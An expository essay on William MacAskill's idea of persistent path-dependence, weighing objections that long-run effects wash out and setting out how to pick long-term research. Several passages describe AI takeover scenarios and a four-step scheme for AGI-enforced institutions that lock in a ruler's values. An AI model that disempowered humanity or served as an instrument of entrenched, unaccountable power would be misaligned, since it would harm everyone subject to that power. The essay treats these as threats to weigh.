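# Using persistent path-dependence to choose long-term research and policy work

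## The claim and the three-part test

Persistent path-dependence is the philosopher William MacAskill's name for an effect that could easily not have happened, that lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably changes the expected value of the future. He set this out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. The idea bears on what someone should look for in a research topic or policy job if they want the work to matter over thousands or millions of years.

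### The washing-out objection

The question comes up most often among longtermists, who hold, roughly, that in a large class of decisions the best thing to do is whatever is best for the long-term future. A common reply is that nobody can do much about the long-term future because the effects of our actions wash out. In *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, MacAskill (2025) says that an action's effects wash out by a given time if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to value after that time. Almost any action changes who meets whom and who is born, and *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) accepts that such changes can make a real difference to the far future. What it calls the washing-out hypothesis concerns only the differences that someone could expect beforehand.

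In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such differences are usually small. For most options, he says, the probability of a long-run impact falls faster than its size grows, so enormous impacts add little to the expected value. Suppose an option's long-run impact follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance of an impact above fifty lives is then less than one in a million. This result depends heavily on the choice of distribution, and Thorstad does not claim that a normal curve always fits. His empirical support comes from persistence studies, a field that looks for long-lasting effects of historical events and often fails to find them. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the most and least heavily bombed areas showed no statistically significant differences in population,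 poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

Lasting effects can still cancel in expectation. For example, a careless driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. When there is this little evidence about long-run value, Thorstad thinks people should divide their probabilities almost evenly between good and bad outcomes, which then largely offset each other. He uses "washing out" only for this cancelling, while MacAskill's definition also covers effects that fade. Thorstad adds that people choose only among options they know about, so an excellent long-term option may exist that nobody can choose in practice.

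In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and claims that nobody can justifiably believe that any action now available will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. He gives three arguments. First, if there is any chance that an action has infinitely many good and bad effects, those swamp the finite ones in any calculation. Second, people are clueless about whether such distant effects would be good or bad, even for nuclear war or human extinction. Third, small risks compound. Suppose that, if humanity survives the next ten thousand years, it has a 1 per cent chance of nearly eliminating the risk of extinction and locking in good values, and that this outcome then has only a 1 per cent chance of being undone every million years. Once achieved, the outcome has a 0.99^1000 chance of lasting a billion years, or about 0.004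 per cent, which must still be multiplied by the initial 1 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the risk per million years never falls, which MacAskill disputes.

Many people who take the objection seriously make an exception for extinction. Thorstad's own example of a good case is the survey of near-Earth asteroids that the United States began in the 1990s. It has since mapped about 95 per cent of those more than a kilometre across, at a cost of $70 million. Humanity can survive for a very long time, and astronomers have good evidence about impacts and a good record of long-range prediction. To know whether preventing extinction is good, one needs to settle only whether humanity's continued existence is good. From cases like this, people often conclude that anyone who cares about the long run should work on preventing extinction and not on the quality of the surviving future,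 since nobody can predictably improve it. Schwitzgebel makes no such exception, and Thorstad makes a narrower one. He doubts that work on engineered pandemics or rogue AI escapes his objections as asteroid detection does, because the evidence about those risks is weaker and the efforts can backfire.

MacAskill questions what the exception assumes. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Taking both chances as a half leaves a one-in-four chance that the region stays empty. So preventing extinction mostly affects who occupies the region, and someone who expects the replacements to be as good as humans should value the work about 75 per cent less than they otherwise would. These odds are guesses,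 but the need to compare human civilisation with its possible replacements does not depend on the exact figures.

His point about AI takeover is harder to avoid. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a large civilisation. To call that a long-term loss, one has to judge that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, which is a judgement about the quality of a future, not about whether there is one. Anyone who makes it can no longer claim that such judgements are hopeless, though they can still say that some are much easier than others.

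Greaves and MacAskill had already described what would keep an effect from washing out. Some groups of possible world states are persistent, meaning that once the world enters one, it can be expected to stay there for an extremely long time. An action taken now has a lasting benefit if there are two or more such groups, they differ greatly in value, the world is not yet in any of them but may soon settle into one, and the action shifts the odds towards the better one. Extinction is their clearest example, but they also discuss a takeover by AI and an authoritarian ruler who hands power to an AI that shares his goals.

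### Where the essay sits in the series

*Better Futures* divides ways to improve the long-term future into those that increase Surviving and those that increase Flourishing. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. In the second and third essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that Flourishing is low by default because a very good future is a narrow target that people are unlikely to reach without trying. They compare the task to sailing to an uninhabited island, where success depends on the island's size and distance and on how well the crew can navigate.

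If they are right, there is a great deal to gain, but that matters only to people who can affect it. MacAskill regards doubts about tractability, meaning how much difference effort would make, as the strongest argument against his own position. The fourth essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, addresses part of that doubt by arguing that lasting influence is possible by means other than avoiding catastrophe. The fifth lists actions people could take.

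Its timing depends on AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and compresses decades of technological change into years or less. MacAskill assumes that AGI is at least reasonably likely within the lifetimes of people alive today and that explosive technological development would follow. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his short summary of the essay, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. During such an explosion, several technologies that could make a political order or set of values last would arrive close together.

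### The three conditions

An effect must meet three conditions to overcome the washing-out objection. It must be path-dependent, meaning that history could easily have gone another way, without the effect. It must be extremely persistent, which MacAskill takes to mean that it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, assuming that lifespan is long. And it must predictably influence expected value, so that learning of it should change how valuable a person expects the future to be, even the very distant future.

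In a footnote he matches these conditions to contingency, persistence and significance, in that order. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, define the three factors for some feature of the world and some event that affects it. Let V be the total value the feature contributes and T the time it lasts, given the event. Let ΔV and ΔT be the changes the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

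- significance = ΔV / ΔT
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplying persistence, contingency and significance gives ΔV, the value the event adds. In the paper's example, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. The event makes the feature present in all four periods instead of only the second and third. Persistence is 4. Contingency is one half, because two of the four periods depend on the event. Significance is 4.5, the average value of the two extra periods. The product is 9, which equals the sum of the two extra periods' values, 1 and 8.

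Because the three factors are multiplied, an effect needs all of them. A keyboard layout might last for centuries and matter very little. A great invention that someone else would have made a year later has high significance but low contingency. When outcomes are uncertain, multiplying the factors' expected values does not generally give the expected value of their product, so MacAskill and colleagues redefine the factors in terms of expected totals. Their basic version is most intuitive when an event makes a feature last longer. For events that change how good each year is, they sketch an alternative in which significance is V/T, the feature's average value per unit of time, and contingency is ΔV/V, the share of its total value that depends on the event.

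MacAskill illustrates the conditions with an example. Suppose someone builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and it does what its developers intend. Either the United States or China then becomes the global hegemon, the one dominant power. If the race was close, the first condition holds, because the result could easily have gone the other way. The second condition requires that the long-run outcome still depend on which country became the hegemon. Neither government has to survive in its present form, and MacAskill expects that the regime might change dramatically whichever country leads.

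The third condition is the difficult one. Someone who thinks the two futures are equally good in expectation can agree that the race is open and its effects permanent, but still find no persistent path-dependence in it, because the result would not change how good they expect the future to be. MacAskill sees no strong reason to hold a view about AI-run civilisation while refusing to form one about this case. He thinks human-led futures probably vary dramatically in value, even if any two of them resemble each other far more than either resembles an AI-led one. That is a reason to think the stakes are high, but he leaves open which country to prefer.

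### Why "path-dependence" and not "lock-in"

Writers on this subject more often use the term "lock-in", but MacAskill avoids making it his central term because it suggests a state that society cannot escape. A ruler who keeps shaping society to his liking indefinitely could change his mind at any time, but never will. MacAskill regards cases like this as central to what people worry about, and a definition that requires escape to be impossible would exclude them.

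One could instead define lock-in as a state of society that will very probably persist. This definition depends on what counts as the same state. If the criteria are loose enough, a pleasant and open society that lasts a few thousand years counts as a persisting state, though few people would call it locked in. If they are too strict, the definition misses a society confined to an endless cycle of boom and bust, because its condition keeps changing. It also misses the hegemony case, where the regime may change many times but the result of the race still matters.

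The definition he likes best comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of civilisation locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. The feature doesn't have to appear at once and then stay fixed. *AGI and Lock-in* singles out global value lock-in, where all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

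This definition has no sharp boundary, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no agreed size. A fall from ten plausible outcomes to one would surely count, but a fall from ten to seven might not. MacAskill concludes that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, and he worries that the term "lock-in" leads people to underestimate what they can do. On his view, a project can be worth a lot if it lastingly shifts the odds between futures that differ in value, even if it isn't certain to make anything permanent.

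The essay argues that persistent path-dependence is possible, but it does not rank projects. MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will happen, only that they are likely enough to make work on them valuable. He estimates that about a third of the expected variance in the future's value will disappear this century. MacAskill and colleagues judge problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and their three factors help to estimate only importance. An event can be contingent, lasting and very significant even if a given researcher has no way to influence it, or if plenty of capable people are already trying. Someone using the essay to choose work therefore has to ask what would make the effect last, then whether their own work would change the outcome for the better, and then whether that work is a better use of the next few years than the alternatives.

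## Step one: ask what would make the effect last

History gives good reason to doubt that anything done now will matter in a million years. Civilisation has changed constantly, and almost nothing seems to have had lasting effects. MacAskill grants this for the sake of argument, though he thinks past actions have had more lasting effects than it seems. Before the Industrial Revolution, for example, inventing something earlier made every later generation richer.

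His main reply is that the causes of change may end. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, then settles in one slot. The analogy shows only that a long period of change can stop. To argue that this one might, he has to say what drives the change and what would remove it. A reader's comment under *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a forum post summarising the essay, gives the shortest version of the argument. Technological, economic and demographic change causes much of the change in values and institutions. After a burst of rapid transformation, those causes will slow greatly, so values and institutions will change more slowly too. Values could still shift for other reasons, such as persuasion or the arrival of a new generation, but some of the seven mechanisms in the essay would stop those too.

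### More control over the future

Rulers have always had to rely on other people to carry out their wishes after they are gone. Institutions enforced by AGI would end that reliance. MacAskill takes the argument from *AGI and Lock-in* and imagines a global hegemon that wants to keep some constitution in force for ever. It could proceed in four steps:

1. Align an AGI, so that it understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
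2. Empower it, either by letting it run the country or by building all military and police AIs to obey the constitution and refer disputes to it.
3. Copy its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and store them in several places so that no single accident or attack destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the AGIs now in service, which go on learning, have kept their original goals.

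Later judges read constitutions differently, and the fourth step addresses this weakness. Checking against the original AGI would be like being able to ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant. But the whole process depends on the first step, because if the original AGI has the wrong goal, checking against it preserves the mistake.

One country could adopt the scheme at home without a world government, and the result would last if that country later became the hegemon or kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty this way, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would keep to it. Verifying this would take much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its weights.

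Immortality would end the turnover of rulers. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, or train an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have lived on and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar effect for biological people.

Even if rulers still died, their values could survive them. Values have drifted in part because children don't inherit them exactly, and the ability to design successors would stop that drift. MacAskill expects most new beings after AGI to be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen. A dictator with such subjects would not need to watch them, because they would sincerely support him. Designing successors could also lock in values without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works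 the same way, a well-meaning generation might end it by giving its successors its own moral views.

A long-lived ruler might still change his mind. Strong self-modification, the ability to choose one's own beliefs and preferences precisely, would let him prevent that. A zealot could make himself certain of his religion, whatever evidence he later met. He could also adopt a preference along with a desire to keep it, such as wanting to obey a teacher and wanting to go on wanting that. This matters for the long term only if the people who do it also hold power for a very long time.

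### Fewer disruptions

Someone with all these tools could still lose control to events. New technology has often upset the existing order, but it would stop doing so at technological maturity, when civilisation has discovered essentially everything it can. Well before then, better forecasting would help rulers avoid many mistakes, and better technology would make droughts and epidemics less dangerous to their rule.

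Concentrating power in a world government, or in a country with no serious rival, would remove competition, which is one of the main pressures that have forced states to change. The future would not be completely settled, because a world dictator might still give up power or reflect at length on what to do with it, but somebody would be much more likely to try to settle it.

The last mechanism, defence-dominance, would end conquest by making territory so much easier to hold than to seize that even weak states could keep theirs. Castles and trenches gave defenders this kind of advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. For the effect to last, the advantage would have to survive until technological maturity and continue after it.

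Space may provide one. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not, though he isn't confident, that defenders could hold a star system against attack. The attacker would have to move resources across many light years, probably in full view. Its information about targets would be years old, so the defender could make them hard to hit by moving them at random. A dust cloud around the system would force the attacker to slow down, because hitting even a speck of dust at close to the speed of light causes a violent explosion. The defender could also threaten to destroy whatever the attacker had come for.

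If this is right, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. A finders-keepers rule would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement could also begin soon after an intelligence explosion, since a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small, fast probes throughout the Milky Way and to other galaxies. But MacAskill notes that fixed ownership is not lock-in by itself, because ideas can spread without any territory changing owners. So a project on property rights in space may well have a lasting effect on who owns the stars without determining what the owners do with them.

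One reviewer of the series has proposed four additions to the list. Control of information would remove another cause of change by keeping people from facts and arguments that might change their minds. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) also treats the way people form beliefs as one of five areas where AI could have effects lasting many generations. A ban on new technology would produce some of the stability of technological maturity without the discoveries, although somebody would have to enforce it everywhere. If each small change to a generation of successors encouraged more in the same direction, the changes could add up until the descendants were unrecognisable. Nothing would stay fixed, but the outcome would still depend on how the process began.

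The fourth addition is the alignment of the AI systems that advise people on decisions. A single group that set the goals of everyone's AI advisers could steer society in a predictable direction. If each person aligned their own adviser, the effects might be just as large, but nobody could predict their direction, and unpredictable effects fail the essay's third condition.

### Lock-in escape velocity

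None of this technology exists yet in the form the argument needs, but MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come before it does, because people who hold power briefly can use the time to extend their hold. Suppose the leaders of a new world government will very probably stay in office for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, by analogy with longevity escape velocity, the idea that a person could live indefinitely if medicine kept raising life expectancy faster than they aged, even if nobody had yet found a cure for ageing.

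He applies the idea to the founders of the United States, whose constitution has carried liberal values, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI-enforced institutions then embody those values, the founders will have shaped the very long-term future. The same dynamic could serve better ends than a ruler's ambition. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* applies it to short periods of collective reflection that people use to secure longer ones.

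Whether an effect lasts depends on how its hazard rate changes. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance that the effect survives to time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

Even a small constant risk of ending each year will eliminate almost all such effects over a long enough period. At 0.1 per cent a year, about 0.005 per cent would survive 10,000 years. Schwitzgebel also assumed a constant risk in his calculation in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies a constant rate to foresight, assuming a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that historical trends no longer apply. At that rate, the trends have about an even chance of lasting 35 years.

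Escape velocity makes the rate fall. The figures below are illustrations of the arithmetic, and nobody has measured these risks.

| Assumed chance of ending | Survives 10,000 years | Survives a billion years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent every year | 0.005% | effectively 0 | 0 |
| 10 per cent in each period, with periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on | 35% | 6% | 0 |
| 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, over the same periods | 81% | 81% | 81% |
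| A yearly rate of 1/(t ln t), starting in year 10 | 25% | 11% | 0 |

In the second row, a billion years takes about 27 periods, so the chance of surviving that long is 0.9^27, or about 6 per cent. The chance keeps falling towards zero because every further period carries the same 10 per cent risk. A regime has a positive chance of lasting for ever only if the total hazard over all future time is finite, as it is in the third row. Nearly 17 of that row's 19 percentage points of failure risk fall in the first 70 years, so anyone hoping to undo such a regime would have to act early.

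MacAskill gives this condition in a footnote and adds that it requires the hazard rate to fall faster than 1/t. That is correct for a rate that always falls, but a rate can meet this requirement and still fail the condition. The rate in the last row, 1/(t ln t), falls faster than 1/t, but its total grows without limit, as ln(ln t), so the effect ends eventually.

To count as persistent path-dependence, though, an effect only has to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. If civilisation lasts a billion years, the effect in the second row has an expected duration of about 70 million years, compared with 1,000 years at the constant rate of 0.1 per cent. A reader can therefore reject the idea of permanent lock-in and still accept that some effects would last long enough to count.

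### What could undo it

Is there any reason to expect the hazard rate to fall? In the model in Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, it doesn't. Someone tries to put the world into a better state, and the benefit lasts until the first "exogenous nullifying event", after which it no longer matters whether the attempt succeeded. The event can be negative, destroying the better state, or positive, bringing it about anyway, as when another species rebuilds civilisation after humans die out. These events arrive at a constant rate r, so the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt).

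In Tarsney's main example, a donor can spend $1 million either on reducing the risk of extinction or on public health in poor countries, where it would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. With cautious guesses for the other quantities, and assuming that people eventually settle other stars, reducing extinction risk has the higher expected value if r, the rate of nullifying events, is below about 0.000135 a year, or one every 7,400 years. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the rate has to be below roughly one every 83 million years. These thresholds depend heavily on the other guesses, and Tarsney expects more realistic guesses to favor the long-term option more.

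He keeps r constant partly to make things hard for longtermists, and partly because solving the dangers to humanity's survival that worry people now would be only weak evidence that the total danger will fall. Most of those dangers were unimaginable a century ago, and new technology may bring others. This argument holds until humanity reaches technological maturity, if it ever does.

Uncertainty about the hazard rate changes the calculation even if the true rate is constant. Suppose the rate is either 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent a year, with equal probability. An effect that has survived 1,000 years almost certainly has the lower rate, so its expected hazard falls from about 0.5 per cent a year to nearly 0.001 per cent. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years was close to a half, whereas with a known rate of 0.5 per cent it would have been less than one in a hundred. Tarsney points out that uncertainty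 about r does the same in his model.

He suspects that reforms to institutions and values have a higher r than work against extinction, because later people could more easily undo them, or achieve the same thing even if today's reformers fail. This counts against much ordinary political work as a way to affect the far future. AGI-enforced institutions would weaken both reasons, because they would make it hard for later people to repeal a good constitution or to replace a bad one with a good one.

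### How likely this is, and how soon

MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have persistently path-dependent effects. In August 2025, when he published the essay, the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100, on one definition. He also thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would set off explosive technological and industrial growth, which would make lasting effects likelier in four ways:

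- Capabilities would grow so fast that a small lead could become a decisive one, leaving one country or alliance far ahead of the rest.
- Governments facing new weapons and disruptive ideologies would want surveillance and other controls, which would also help them stay in power.
- Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would have a selfish reason to hold on, even if they cared nothing for what came after them.
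- If star systems are easy to defend, settling them would create lasting effects whether or not anyone intended it.

His evidence that people would use such power is that they have often tried to. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect, that killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Mass, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Mass. The English case supports his claim about motives, but it also shows how quickly a successor could reverse such an attempt, so his claim that future attempts would succeed depends on the technology.

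Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own case that this century could be decisive. He calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) objects more generally to writers who defend a bold claim about the future by giving it a modest probability, say 1 per cent, and then appealing to the enormous stakes. He argues that anyone can invent high-stakes scenarios, such as one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everybody for a very long time. Most such scenarios exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities, and a claim needs evidence before it deserves as much as 1 per cent.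 Each additional modest probability in the argument also lowers the expected value.

Thorstad was answering the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog on extinction risk, and did not mention MacAskill's essay. Chappell replied that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default and require everyone else to argue for theirs. That seems fair, but it leaves the two sides with no agreed way to choose a number.

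The complaint applies only partly to the essay. Besides assigning a probability to permanence, MacAskill names causes of change and describes what would remove each of them, which is the kind of direct argument Thorstad asks for. He also doesn't need every mechanism to work, since AGI-enforced institutions might be enough without immortality or space settlement. But nearly all the mechanisms depend on AGI, so they could easily fail together, and his probabilities for the later steps are judgements with no track record. The uncertainty argument for a falling hazard rate is more vulnerable to the complaint, because a small credence in a very low rate can account for almost all of an effect's expected duration. Someone who relies on that argument needs to justify that credence.

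### Questions to ask of a project

The first question about a proposed project is which mechanism would preserve its effect. The answer has to be more specific than "better institutions last", since most institutions have not lasted. For rules on dividing up star systems, the mechanism could be defence-dominance, and for work on who may set the goals of military AIs, it could be AGI-enforced institutions. If no mechanism fits, the work may still be worth doing for its benefits over the next few decades.

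The next question is when the mechanism would arrive, because until then the effect faces ordinary political risks. A law with a 2 per cent chance of repeal each year has about a two-in-three chance of lasting 20 years and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. A reform that must survive until AGI can make it last is therefore a much better prospect if AGI is close, or if the reform makes its own repeal less likely over time.

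The last question is what could still undo the effect once the mechanism is in place. For the rules on star systems, the dangers include a new weapon that makes stars easy to seize and a hegemon that discards the rules before settlement begins. Tarsney's positive events also belong here. If other people would have adopted much the same rules ten years later, before settlement began, the project would have contributed almost nothing, even if the rules lasted a billion years.

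## Step two: ask whether the work changes the outcome for the better

A project has to change the outcome, and the change has to be good. Even if an effect lasts a billion years, the person who worked for it made almost no difference if other people would have brought it about anyway. An effect that depended entirely on that person can still turn out to be harmful.

### Would it have happened anyway?

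If people after AGI work out what is good and pursue it, or strike bargains that give people of every moral view most of what they want, then much of today's work on values and institutions would only hasten a result that was coming anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that nobody should count on this, though they found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected something like it, even under a dictator.

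People today widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any goal. This agreement is no evidence that people will still agree once technology lets them pursue their final goals directly. They may not, since a life designed for the most intense pleasure would look very different from one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible.

Past moral progress is weak evidence too. Liberal values may have spread because particular countries won particular wars, or because industrial economies favour them, and these causes might not continue after AGI. Many reforms also happened because the victims campaigned for them, but chickens can't campaign, and companies could design digital minds never to complain.

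AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people would still have to want to act on the answers. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't care to follow them. If there are none, people who start with different views would have little reason to converge. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences is best. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. By the series' rough figures, billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

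Trade is more promising, because it doesn't require everyone to agree. If most people wanted a pleasant life in the Milky Way and a small minority wanted to fill the other galaxies with happiness, both groups could have nearly everything they wanted. But the minority needs some power to bargain with, and two groups that want the same resources for different purposes have little to trade. Threats could also ruin the result. If groups used 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats, that would reduce the future's value by at most 2 percentage points if bad things count as much as good ones, but it would make the future worse than nothing if bad things count 100 times as much.

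Thinking this through still made MacAskill more hopeful. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

If c is the chance that later people would reach the same result whatever anyone does now, a project has only 1 − c of its apparent value. This discount is largest for work that promotes a particular answer, for example on what rights AIs should have, because later people might find the answer themselves. It hardly affects work to stop a dictator from denying later people a say, since without one they can't converge on anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people should act mostly as if broad convergence is possible, because much more value is at stake in the futures where it happens.

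### Lasting effects with no known direction

The most serious objection to using the essay to choose work comes from one reviewer of the series. The reviewer accepts that events this century could easily go either way and have extremely persistent effects, but says MacAskill gives no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects would be good.

The reviewer gives the example of immortality, which MacAskill worries would keep the same rulers in power, with the same values, indefinitely. But people who lived for thousands of years might also become much wiser, because they could learn from their mistakes in ways that people who die at eighty cannot. Which is more likely depends partly on whether moral progress comes from people changing their minds or from new people replacing them, and nobody knows which it is. Someone could spend a career speeding up or slowing down life extension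 and have an enormous lasting effect without knowing whether it was good or bad.

The reviewer slightly overstates the gap, since MacAskill does give reasons to think dictatorship would be bad. But his estimate that about a third of the expected variance in the future's value will disappear this century doesn't fill that gap. He doesn't explain in the Forethought essay how he reached the estimate, and adds only that most of the drop in variance will come from things other than extinction and AI takeover.

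Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. Let V be the value of the future and C everything that happens this century. The law of total variance divides the spread into two parts:

Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C])

E[Var(V | C)] is the average uncertainty about the future's value that would remain after seeing how this century went. Var(E[V | C]) measures how much the future's expected value depends on how this century goes. MacAskill estimates that the first term is two thirds of the total variance and the second is one third.

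Suppose the century is equally likely to go well or badly. On some scale, the future is worth 60 on average after a good century and 40 after a bad one, and the remaining variance is 200 in either case. The overall average is 50, so the century contributes a variance of 10², or 100, out of a total of 300. Raising the chance of a good century by one percentage point would raise the overall average by 0.2. But the variance would be the same if a coin toss decided how the century went and nobody could change the odds, or if people could change the odds but couldn't tell which of their actions improved them.

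Discoveries also reduce expected variance. If astronomers learned this century whether aliens already occupied most of the nearby galaxies, uncertainty about the future's value would probably fall a great deal, even though no human action had changed the outcome.

The estimate therefore supports the claim that this century matters a great deal. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, MacAskill goes further and says the events he describes are likely enough to make steering them very valuable. That conclusion requires the further premise that people can tell which way to steer.

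We can account for the risk of harm by multiplying the benefit a project would bring if it worked by its net factor, which is the probability that it helps minus the probability that it does an equal amount of harm. If a project has a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of harming, its net factor is 0.2, so its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would bring if it worked. At even odds the expected benefit is zero, however high the stakes. If there is also an even chance that later people would reach the same result anyway, and would undo any harm, the expected benefit of the 60/40 project falls to a tenth.

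Research on whether a project would make the outcome better or worse can be worth a lot. Moving the odds of improvement from 60/40 to 70/30 doubles the net factor (the chance of improving the outcome minus the chance of worsening it), which is worth as much as doubling the project's influence. Research might also show that the odds are 40/60 instead, in which case the right thing to do is the opposite of the original plan.

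### The comparison with extinction and AI takeover

MacAskill replies that people who work on extinction and AI takeover for the sake of the far future already make judgements of this kind. He roughly estimates a one-in-four chance that the region would stay empty if humans died out.

Let H be the expected value of a human civilisation and R the expected value of a replacement, if there is one. Preventing extinction then gains H − 0.75R. If replacements would be just as good as humans, the gain is 0.25H, which is 75 per cent less than H, the reduction MacAskill gives. If they would be half as good, the gain is 0.625H. If they would be more than a third better, preventing human extinction makes the far future worse. MacAskill notes that whatever ended intelligent life on Earth might well also make the planet uninhabitable, which would make a replacement less likely and prevention more valuable.

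AI takeover raises the same question even if humans survive. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an AI that takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps humans alive as people have conserved giant pandas. How bad a takeover would be also depends on the AI. MacAskill thinks an AI that took over might fill space with something worthless like paperclips, something horrific, or a flourishing civilisation of its own.

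Putting AI takeover first while dismissing other work on the future's quality is therefore a double standard, but people can avoid it in more than one way. Schwitzgebel already does, because he thinks people are clueless about extinction as well. Others could keep opposing AI takeover because it might kill everyone alive, without making any claim about the far future.

Some comparisons are also easier than others. We have fairly good reasons to expect that an AI pursuing a goal nobody chose would waste the future, but much less basis for judging whether immortality would make the future better or worse. MacAskill's reply doesn't provide the knowledge needed to make any particular comparison.

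### Cluelessness

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill distinguish simple cluelessness from conscious unawareness. Simple cluelessness concerns the unforeseeable side effects of almost any action, such as who is born. These effects give no reason to choose one way or the other. Conscious unawareness means knowing that one has not thought of every relevant possibility. It is a bigger problem for work on AI or space, where the most important consideration may not have been raised yet.

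Tarsney's model doesn't help here. It assumes that the state someone is aiming for is better, and asks how long the benefit would last.

Being clueless is also different from thinking the odds are even. Someone who thinks they are even has a net factor of zero, and a small piece of favourable evidence is enough to make the project worth supporting. Someone who can't say whether the chance of helping is 40 per cent or 60 per cent has a net factor anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. The same evidence might move that range to between −0.15 and 0.25, and they still couldn't tell whether to go ahead.

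MacAskill reports that many people who worked on s-risks (risks of astronomical amounts of suffering) found them so hard to reduce that they concluded they were clueless. He treats this as one reason to favour work on making good futures better. But that work may face much the same difficulty, and he expects many of the ideas on his own list to prove misguided or even harmful.

### Futures worse than nothing

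The series models the future's value as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, so it can never be negative. The reviewer objects that the future could easily have negative value. People might spread suffering wild animals across the universe, treat digital minds as property or punish wrongdoers far too harshly. In those cases, work that increased humanity's power would do harm.

In an online discussion of the series, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill don't think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore, but left them out to keep the argument focused. That is reasonable in an essay, but someone choosing what to work on has to consider these futures because they can change whether a project does good or harm. MacAskill gives bad things like suffering roughly four to ten times the weight of good things like happiness, though he expects people to create bad things less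 often than they miss chances to create good ones. At a weight of ten, a future is worse than nothing if it contains more than one part suffering to ten parts happiness.

An example from the series' supplement, which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, shows how little it might take. The world is equally likely to be well run or badly run:

| | Value of the future if it survives | Risk of catastrophe |
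|---|---|---|
| Well run | 19% of the best feasible future | 2% |
| Badly run | 1% | 38% |

The average value is 10 per cent. But 95 per cent of preventable catastrophes are in the badly run world, so a future saved by preventing one is worth only 1.9 per cent on average.

If the value of the badly run future falls from 1 per cent to −1 per cent, the average over both worlds is still 9 per cent, but the average value of a saved future falls to zero. At −2 per cent, preventing the catastrophe makes the long run worse in expectation, even though the future as a whole still looks good. MacAskill and Trammell mention this possibility in a footnote. The calculation covers only the long run, and a catastrophe would still be terrible for the people alive at the time.

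### Working where the direction is clearer

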